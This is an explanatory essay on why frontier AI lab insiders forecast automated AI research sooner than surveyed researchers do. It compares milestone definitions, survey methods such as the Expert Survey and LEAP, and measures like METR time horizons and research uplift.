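# Why AI lab insiders expect automated AI research sooner than surveyed researchers do

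## Frontier labs, surveyed researchers and the automation of AI research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of the people who build AI systems. People at frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models, often expect it within a few years. Researchers who answer large surveys have mostly predicted later dates for comparable milestones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028 (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). Almost 3,000 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a combined estimate of a 50% chance of AI doing all human work better and more cheaply by 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

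The two dates refer to slightly different events. An AI that can do AI research might still be unable to do a surgeon's job. That difference must account for some of the nineteen years between the dates, but the rest still needs explaining.

### What AI research consists of

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines AI research and development, or AI R&D, as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This covers data collection, training procedures and chip design as well as new algorithms. The report came out of a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 for lab researchers, academics, officials and forecasters.

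AI research runs in a cycle. Someone has an idea, for example that a different mix of training data will make a model better at arithmetic, and decides it is worth testing. Someone writes and debugs the code for an experiment and gathers the data. The experiment then runs, sometimes across many machines, while people watch for signs of failure. Monitoring a large training run can take a lot of improvisation. Finally, the team interprets the results and uses them to develop the next idea.

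Experiments need expensive chips, which are always in short supply, so a lab cannot test every idea its staff have. People in the field use the term "research taste" for the skill of choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue. Toner and colleagues roughly distinguish the tasks of research engineers (writing code, fixing bugs, keeping experiments running) from those of research scientists (forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results, allocating computing power). Most of what AI does well today is the engineers' work.

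### From assistance to the whole cycle

People who forecast the automation of AI research usually expect it to come in stages. In the first, AI speeds up researchers who still make all the decisions. A successful machine learning researcher told the Georgetown workshop that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would otherwise have taken hours. But Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down.

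Later, AI takes over whole sub-tasks. A person supplies a goal and a way to score the result, and AI does everything in between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one such experiment, which the company published in April 2026. Anthropic asked a group of agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to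 production-scale models.

In the final stage, AI runs the whole research cycle, including choosing the problem, and builds its own successor. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and wrote in the same essay that it had not reached this stage and that the outcome was not inevitable.

These stages are not sharply separated. Toner and colleagues deliberately do not distinguish between AI helping a researcher and AI replacing one, because real workflows mix the two. The human job also changes as AI takes over parts of it. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers may spend more of their time checking that AI systems designed and ran the experiments correctly. It may therefore be hard to say exactly when AI took over an AI researcher's job, even in hindsight.

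### Why the date matters

AI research produces systems that can themselves do AI research. In 1964 I. J. Good, one of the first computer scientists, argued that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The modern version of the argument is roughly that a lab puts many copies of its current model to work on better training methods, which let it train a more capable model with the same chips. Copies of the new model then find further improvements, perhaps ones the old model would have missed, and the lab trains again.

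A large part of the argument is the number of researchers that automation could add. Tom Davidson, who studies this scenario at the non-profit Forethought Research, told Transformer that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today. A lab with an automated equivalent could run thousands or millions of copies day and night, if it had enough computing power.

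Automating AI research would not necessarily cause runaway progress. Each discovery makes the next model a better researcher, but the remaining discoveries are harder to make. If research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, progress accelerates. If it grows more slowly, capabilities could level off even with AI doing nearly all of the research. Toner and colleagues call these outcomes "explosion" and "fizzle". Davidson takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, but considers the shortage of computing power the strongest objection to it.

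Even the milder scenarios would leave people less time to notice and respond to new capabilities, and probably less understanding of how the newest systems came about. Toner and colleagues add that much of the acceleration could happen unseen inside companies until its results suddenly appeared outside. A government has to prepare now if it expects this by 2028, but can reasonably wait for more evidence if it expects it in the 2040s. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme scenarios were, but broadly agreed that they were possible and warranted preparation.

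### Who makes the forecasts

Insiders are the labs' leaders and the technical staff who do the research. The best-known forecasts come from leaders such as Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". Technical staff speak in public less often, and outsiders learn their views mainly from interviews, posts and the occasional internal poll that a company publishes.

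Former staff are a separate group because they have worked inside the labs but no longer see the newest models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, a small research group.

Surveyed researchers are chosen because they have published AI research or have recognised expertise. Many are academics and most work outside frontier labs, though a sample of published authors can easily include some lab employees. Forecasts also come from two groups whose members may know little about AI. Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on subjects such as politics and economics. The other group is the users of crowd platforms such as Metaculus, where anyone can enter a probability for a future event. The platform combines the entries into a running forecast and scores participants once the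 outcome is known.

Opinions differ within each of these groups. Jared Leibowich, a superforecaster, told Transformer that the labs' plan to automate AI research frightened him most, "because I'm afraid they might succeed."

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast of when something will happen spreads probability over many years. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2035 and 80% by the end of 2060. The forecaster's median date is 2035, because the chance reaches one half by then. This is different from predicting that the event will happen in 2035, since under the same forecast it could also happen by 2028 or after 2060.

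*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project post (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), reports forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, a co-author, gave a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. By November he and his co-authors all thought 2027 was the likely year, provided that nobody substantially and deliberately slowed development. Headlines that repeat such forecasts can easily omit that kind of condition.

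Lab leaders rarely attach probabilities to their statements. OpenAI, for example, has announced a *goal* of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A company could announce the same goal whether it thought its chance of success was one in three or nine in ten, so the date isn't directly comparable to a survey's median forecast.

A group's median can also hide disagreement among its members. Suppose five people have median dates of 2027, 2028, 2040, 2070 and 2100. The group's median is 2040, a date only one of them gave, and it would stay at 2040 if the two earliest dates moved to 2035 or the latest changed to never. AI researchers may be divided in a similar way. At the Georgetown workshop, participants with strong views tended to fall into two clusters, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much sooner.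 A median across all participants could well have fallen between the two clusters.

### Time horizon and uplift

Much of the argument about dates depends on two measurements. The first is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task an AI agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model itself is often much quicker than the expert.

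According to Anthropic's summary of these measurements, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks about four minutes long in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours a year after that. The length of task that models could complete used to double every seven months and more recently doubled about every four.

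There are two reasons to be careful about extending that line to months or years of work and reading off a date. First, difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of thirty. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Second, nobody knows how far the line has to go. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead once based their forecasts of automated coding on time horizons, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they concede that it is unclear which horizon would be long enough to replace a lab's software engineers, or whether any finite one would.

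They now prefer to work from uplift, which is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, and an uplift of 3 means three times the output. An uplift figure needs a label for what has increased. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but coding is only part of research, and Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR points out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research.

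Uplift to researchers is also usually much larger than the speedup in AI progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. For AI to double that total by speeding up only the algorithms, algorithmic progress must triple to three units a year.

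Researchers' labour is only one ingredient of algorithmic progress, since researchers also need computing power to test ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental computing power matter equally, and the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power). If computing power is fixed, tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that labour must increase about four- to ninefold to double the overall rate of progress, and by more later on, as the easier discoveries run out. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but in this model, when an employee reports being three times as productive, the lab's progress has sped up by much less than a factor of three.

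### How far automation had come by late 2026

By late 2026, AI did most of the coding and a growing share of the experimental work in at least one frontier lab, while people still set the direction. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI, though Anthropic thinks this figure is somewhat too high. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's overall progress, in Cotra's summary, at about twice its earlier pace. METR's tests that month included more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at tasks that called for judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).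 Anthropic likewise says that people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

Besides differences in what forecasters were asked, there are five proposed explanations for why insiders expect AI to take over the rest of AI research so soon. One is that insiders see newer models and private data. Another is that people who already expect fast progress are more likely to join a lab. Commercial and academic incentives may also influence what each side says. Research in a lab may be a different kind of work from research in a university, and perhaps easier to automate. Finally, insiders may tend to extrapolate trends where others look for bottlenecks.

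## How far apart the forecasts are

The gap between insiders and surveyed researchers ranges from about two years to nearly ninety, depending on which forecasts one compares. The early dates are mostly for AI that can do AI research, while the later ones are mostly for AI that can do almost any job, and some of those later forecasts are years old. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of lab staff and outsiders on the date of automated AI research, so anyone measuring the gap has to compare forecasts of different events, made at different times.

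### The early dates

OpenAI has set March 2028 as its goal for a "true automated AI researcher". Hassabis gave a less precise date in 2025, "a few years away", which could mean 2028 or 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Unemployment that high would presumably require very capable AI by about 2030, but Amodei was talking about jobs in general and gave no date there for AI research.

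In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", but it doesn't say how close.

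Some of the earliest dates come from outside the labs. Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project named 2027 as the likely year for their Superhuman AI Researcher, which is probably a harder milestone than OpenAI's and has an earlier date. Their forecast came out in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic had led a number of people to reconsider their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of the revisions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks very rapid progress is coming very soon. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

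### The later dates

The best-known late date is 2047, for machines outperforming people at every task. It comes from the October 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times since 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 results. The respondents' date for the automation of every occupation was 2116, although the two milestones sound much the same.

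Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the survey team wrote to everyone who had published at six leading AI venues and whose contact details they could find. That was about 20,000 people, and 15% of those they reached took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI risk in particular. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. The team asked some respondents for the year by which an event would reach a certain probability, and others for the probability that it would have happened by a certain year. Earlier rounds had shown that people's answers change with the framing, so the researchers use both versions and combine the results.

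All this makes the survey a good record of what published researchers thought in October 2023, but a much weaker guide to what they think now. Since then, AI models have gone from completing software tasks of a few minutes to completing tasks of many hours. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. The full title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the researchers' forecast dates had presumably moved earlier.

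*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. We can't infer much from that result about when they expect AI research to be automated, because people could favour a slowdown whether they expect automation in 2028 or in 2050.

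The most useful recent forecasts from outside the labs come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs the panel and asks the same people new questions every month. The panel includes computer scientists, people from the AI industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer, and the institute reports their forecasts separately.

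Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and be on sale for no more than five times the cost of human labour. An automated researcher that a lab kept for its own use would therefore not count.

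The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates answer the second part of a two-part question. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then said when this would happen if it happened at all. The median expert gave 80% for the first part and, for the second, a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, 50% of 2050 or earlier and 75% of 2065 or earlier.

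Multiplying the two parts gives an ordinary forecast. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert gives about a 40% chance that the panel will agree by 2050, and about a 20% chance that it will agree by 2039. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the second part reaches 62.5%, in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the person with the median answer to one part may not have the median answer to the other. Still, 2050 is probably several years too early to summarize what LEAP's experts expect.

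The panelists were also forecasting each other's opinions. A panelist who expects a qualifying AI in 2040, but thinks most of the panel will take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. The date could also be too early, if most of the panel accepted a system that fell short of the definition.

An earlier LEAP question raised the same issue. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. A commenter objected that this was a misreading, because panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario. If so, a panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the others to choose rapid, would have answered 25%. The 23% is therefore weak evidence of how likely experts thought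 rapid progress was.

LEAP's experts and superforecasters slightly raised their forecasts of AI's impact over nine months. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how large that impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters went from 7.50 to 7.89. These answers came before METR's November assessment, and some panelists may have changed their minds since.

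### The dates side by side

The table gives median dates unless it says otherwise.

| Who | When | Sample | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | Company goal | A "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | 2025 | One lab leader | An automated AI researcher | "A few years away" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | One forecaster, formerly at OpenAI | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
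| Kokotajlo and co-authors | November 2026 | Authors of one forecast | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development | 2027 as the likely year |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Same survey | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Most panelists agree AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
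| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Same event | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Same event | 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP's public sample | Same event | 2037 |

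Forecast dates depend heavily on the event being forecast. In the same few weeks, LEAP's experts gave 2030 for eight-hour software tasks and 2050 for AGI, while experts and superforecasters were only two or three years apart on either question. Much of the twenty-two-year gap between OpenAI's 2028 and LEAP's 2050 could therefore come from comparing one job with nearly all desk jobs, rather than from disagreement between the company and the experts.

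But some of the gap is real. An AI that could do an AI researcher's whole job could presumably also complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours, at least four times out of five. The median LEAP expert expected this narrower ability in 2030. To be consistent, the typical expert should therefore expect an automated AI researcher in 2030 or later. That is at least about two years after OpenAI's goal, and the difference is probably much larger, because research involves much more than software tasks with a clear right answer.

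The same argument gives almost no minimum gap for superforecasters, whose date for the eight-hour tasks was 2028. They may still expect a long wait between that point and an automated researcher. OpenAI's date is only a goal, so the company's actual forecast may be closer to the experts' than its date is.

### Lab researchers and academics

The forecasts compared so far come from a few lab leaders and some very large groups of outsiders. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 working researchers from inside and outside the labs for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics (including five PhD students), and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

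The interviewers asked whether there was already a fairly clear path to automating AI research or whether large obstacles remained. Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path through incremental improvements. The academics had more varied views, and more often thought the field would need conceptual breakthroughs first. Former lab researchers were divided.

Individual answers did not always follow this pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and imagined AI searching through huge numbers of design choices to improve its own training. A PhD student, however, thought current language models could come up with simple ideas but not ones that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance.

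Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could recursively improve itself, and 17 described much the same sequence, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed mostly about how hard the later steps would be. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and both optimists and sceptics often expected coming up with ideas to be harder.

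The study's results are hard to convert into dates because Field and colleagues defined the systems in question as ones able to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models. That is a much lower standard than replacing the researchers, and by late 2026 at least one lab's models had arguably met it. Somebody could see a clear path to such a system and still expect full automation to take decades.

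The sample was not random either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme in AI safety research. The academics they reached were therefore probably more interested in automated AI research than most academics are. One of them doubted that most AI researchers even thought about the problem. A random sample of academics might be more sceptical, or might mostly have no opinion.

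Field developed the study's themes from the transcripts without a second person checking the interpretation. The team then used Claude to sort each interviewee's position into categories such as "clear path" and "major obstacles". The sorting may have worked well, but with only seven lab researchers and nine academics, moving two or three people to a different category would noticeably change the comparison. The study is decent evidence that lab researchers and academics talk about the subject differently, but it doesn't show how large the difference is.

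Larger studies have found less of a divide. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on LEAP, found no systematic difference between the forecasts of computer scientists and those of industry professionals. But "industry" is a broad category that includes people who build products on another company's model, and they may know no more about that company's research than a professor does.

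Karger and colleagues come closer to surveying insiders themselves. In a joint project of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, they collected forecasts from employees of the organisations that build frontier models, as well as from economists, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The median forecast for US economic growth was 2.5% a year in all five groups, and every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Differences between the groups were small compared with those within them.

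Similar growth forecasts are weak evidence that insiders' expectations are ordinary, because a forecast of economic growth reveals very little about when someone expects automated AI research. Karger and colleagues also described a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days. When the economists assumed this scenario, they still forecast growth of only 3.5%. An AI company employee could therefore be confident that AI will do all AI research by 2030 and still give a growth forecast close to everyone else's.

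The researchers likewise found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress. The study also included few insiders. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) counts 52 "AI industry and policy experts" in the study, so company employees were only some of that group.

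The study is better evidence that not everyone outside the labs expects AI to stall. Economists gave an average 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Even in the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days.

### Leaders and their staff

The larger divide may be between lab leaders and everyone else, including their own employees. Karger and colleagues' study gives this some support. Amodei suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. In the following months, the median AI company employee in the study expected only a small decline in the share of people working or looking for work, about what an ageing population would cause anyway.

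These two forecasts are not strictly comparable. People who lose their jobs and look for new ones still belong to the labour force, so unemployment could rise a lot without much change in the figure the employees were predicting. Amodei also described a possibility, while the employees gave their central expectations. Even so, given the answers on both employment and growth, the median employee probably did not expect upheaval on the scale Amodei described.

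By contrast, more than a thousand AI lab employees signed a statement that their companies could be close to automating AI research. Some went further in their comments, including Shengjia Zhao, who wrote that the labs were "very close to AI that can exceed even the best people" on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger was more guarded, beginning with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity".

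A petition cannot show how common either view is. Nobody knows how many employees read the statement and decided not to sign. The signers endorsed a request for better tools to pace development, and a person might reasonably want those tools ready even if they thought automated AI research was fifteen years away. The sentence about being close also describes what the companies believe, so an employee could agree with it and personally expect a later date.

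No single division between groups fits all of the forecasts. Separating leaders from everyone else leaves out the independent forecasters. The AI Futures Project's date is earlier than OpenAI's, and none of its forecasters has a product to sell to the labs' customers. Separating people who spend their time thinking about automated AI research from people who don't doesn't fit either. Several of the academics in Field and colleagues' study had published on self-improving AI, yet the academics as a group were more doubtful than the lab researchers.

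A survey of lab staff would settle much of this, but no lab appears to have published a representative poll on when its employees expect automated AI research. Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, but about how much more they were getting done with AI. Field and colleagues mention two earlier interview studies of researchers' views on automation, with eight and five participants. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. The 2027 date was a premise of the question, so the survey could not measure how many people expected it.

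## What counts as an automated AI researcher

People who give dates for automated AI research have at least seven milestones in mind. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached one of the easiest. The hardest requires AI to outperform skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and to be available to buy at a tolerable price. Two people who expect the same future can therefore give very different dates, so some of the gap between insiders and surveyed researchers may come from differing definitions.

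### Seven milestones

Field and colleagues used the loosest definition in their interviews, AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They kept it broad so that people would describe what they themselves expected. One interviewee's threshold was AI that made researchers ten times as productive, while some would wait until "researchers are not needed anymore". Another saw no clear threshold and thought of AI as adding to the supply of labour.

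One of OpenAI's two milestones is an "automated research intern" that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person days. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it now had one. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

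The "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI wants by March 2028 would "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment". It could also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). The company's announcement doesn't specify how good those questions would have to be, or how much supervision the system could need and still qualify. OpenAI could presumably reach this milestone and still need most of its researchers.

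Field and colleagues also quote a stricter definition by Daniel Eth, under which AI must be able to "substitute for any remote R&D workers" at the leading AI companies. Because of the word "any", an AI that wrote all of a lab's code and ran all of its experiments would not meet this definition if the lab still needed two people to decide which experiments to run.

Lifland and colleagues go further with their Superhuman AI Researcher, which requires that a company would rather "rely solely on automated AI researchers" than employ the best people without AI. The test compares two whole workforces, so a very large number of fast AI researchers might pass it even if a few people were still better than any single AI.

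The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked when the occupation of "AI researcher" would become fully automatable, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". OpenAI's supervised researcher would not qualify, because the machines must be unaided. The definition doesn't specify whether they must beat a typical researcher or the best one, so this milestone could be easier or harder to reach than the Superhuman AI Researcher.

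The AGI that LEAP's panelists forecast is the broadest of the seven, because AI research is only one of the occupations it covers. A lab could automate all its research and still be years away from a product that outperforms good lawyers and accountants.

### How the definitions differ

The definitions differ in how much of the work AI must do. Chan and colleagues treat automation as a matter of degree, from using AI to suggest hypotheses to having teams of AI researchers do everything. Automating the last few per cent of the work could take as long as automating the rest. As OpenAI pointed out in its announcement, the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. A forecaster could reasonably expect 90% automation many years before 100%.

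Definitions also differ in how well AI must do the work. Thousands of people write papers good enough for a leading AI conference, but very few make discoveries that change how labs train their models. The Forecasting Research Institute's main definition of AGI requires better work than a 90th-percentile professional's, but a footnote in the same post refers to "top human performance". AI could easily take several more years to meet the higher standard in a field where the best people are far better than the merely good.

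Definitions also differ on whether AI must be doing the work or only be able to do it. The Expert Survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". It counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not the lab chose to. A task could therefore count as feasible up to a year before any system could do it.

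Adoption could take much longer, since a lab has to connect the system to its tools and learn when to trust it. Chan and colleagues warn that, for this reason, good benchmark results may not translate directly into productivity. They propose measuring what AI can do separately from how far a company has automated its research. Measures of automation include the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and the share of the research budget spent on capital.

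Finally, a model may exist inside one lab long before anyone outside can use it. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to keep research-capable models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. One argued that $100,000 of computing power might produce research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a lab would lose money by selling access. A private model would not count as AGI under LEAP's definition.

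| Milestone | Work it covers | Standard | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful contribution | Some part of frontier AI development | None given | A capable system, anywhere |
| Research intern | Well-defined tasks, some taking days | Completes them under human direction | A system inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Research on deep learning and alignment | Makes progress under human supervision | A system inside OpenAI |
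| Eth's definition | Every remote R&D job at leading AI companies | Can replace the worker | A capable system, anywhere |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | All of a company's AI research | Company prefers it to the best people without AI | A system inside one lab |
| AI researcher occupation | The whole occupation | Better and cheaper than human workers | Only the technical possibility |
| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost | A product on sale |

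None of the seven milestones requires a company to have laid off its researchers. All seven might be reached before the labs cut any research jobs, so job losses may be a late sign of automated AI research.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

The Expert Survey also tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning people different questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact text. One group forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other forecast when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do any job better and at lower cost than people. The first question yielded a date of 2047 from 1,714 usable answers, and the second yielded 2116 from 774.

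This is odd because jobs consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or at least be close. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar knowledge, careers and incentives. Private information, selection and other differences between insiders and outsiders therefore can't explain the 69-year gap. The gap also isn't a fluke of one survey, since the two dates were more than sixty years apart in 2016 and 2022 too.

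Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that respondents did not see tasks and occupations as closely connected. Another is that only the people forecasting "every task" were told to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major disruption. The difference in instructions seems unlikely to explain much, because the other respondents would have had to notice that their instructions did not rule out a catastrophe, and then expect one serious enough to delay AI by decades.

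The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before forecasting when all occupations would be automated, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and gave a date for it. After that, they could hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. The occupations named most often were in computing and mathematics, ahead of the sciences and healthcare, so many AI researchers apparently thought that work like their own would be among the last to be automated.

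Respondents may also have pictured a "task" as something short and well specified, such as folding laundry or writing a simple program. A job also includes vaguer responsibilities, like noticing that a project is going wrong. Some may have left physical work out of "tasks" but included it in "occupations". The survey didn't test whether respondents interpreted the terms in these ways.

Part of the difference between the task and occupation forecasts comes from how they were calculated. They are much closer at the early end, with a 10% chance by 2027 for every task and by 2037 for every occupation. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, the latest being 2073 for occupations. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so for these respondents any occupation forecast after 2073 is an extrapolation.

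The averaging also gives a lot of weight to people who answered "never". If a quarter of a group thinks something will never happen, the rest must average 67% before the whole group reaches 50%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. Pooling the answers to the two questions gives another date, 2073.

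The form of the question affected forecasts of the same event. Respondents who named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better than humans gave answers equivalent to 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years gave answers equivalent to 2057.

The survey data therefore support 2047 and 2116 equally well as the year by which researchers expect human-level AI, and anyone who quotes a single date is choosing between them. Respondents' answers to another question give some reason to prefer 2047. The team asked them how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, or about 2042.

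Changes in the forecasts over time are easier to trust than the dates themselves, because the wording stayed the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and their forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. These shifts don't establish when either will happen.

### The survey's answer for AI researchers

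On the survey team's chart, the date for fully automating the occupation of AI researcher falls after 2047 and before 2116, later than the dates for surgeons and for all 39 individual tasks in the survey. In aggregate, respondents expected machines to do every task better than people before they could do an AI researcher's job. Different people made the two forecasts, so no single respondent necessarily believed this, but the combined result makes the occupation date hard to take at face value.

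The date is also unstable. AI Impacts reported that it had shifted earlier by 25 years in the fourteen months since the 2022 survey. Respondents skipped one version of this question more often than any other question in the survey. About 10% of those who saw it gave no answer, compared with an average of 4% across the survey's opinion questions. Perhaps AI researchers found their own job especially hard to forecast, or just disliked the question.

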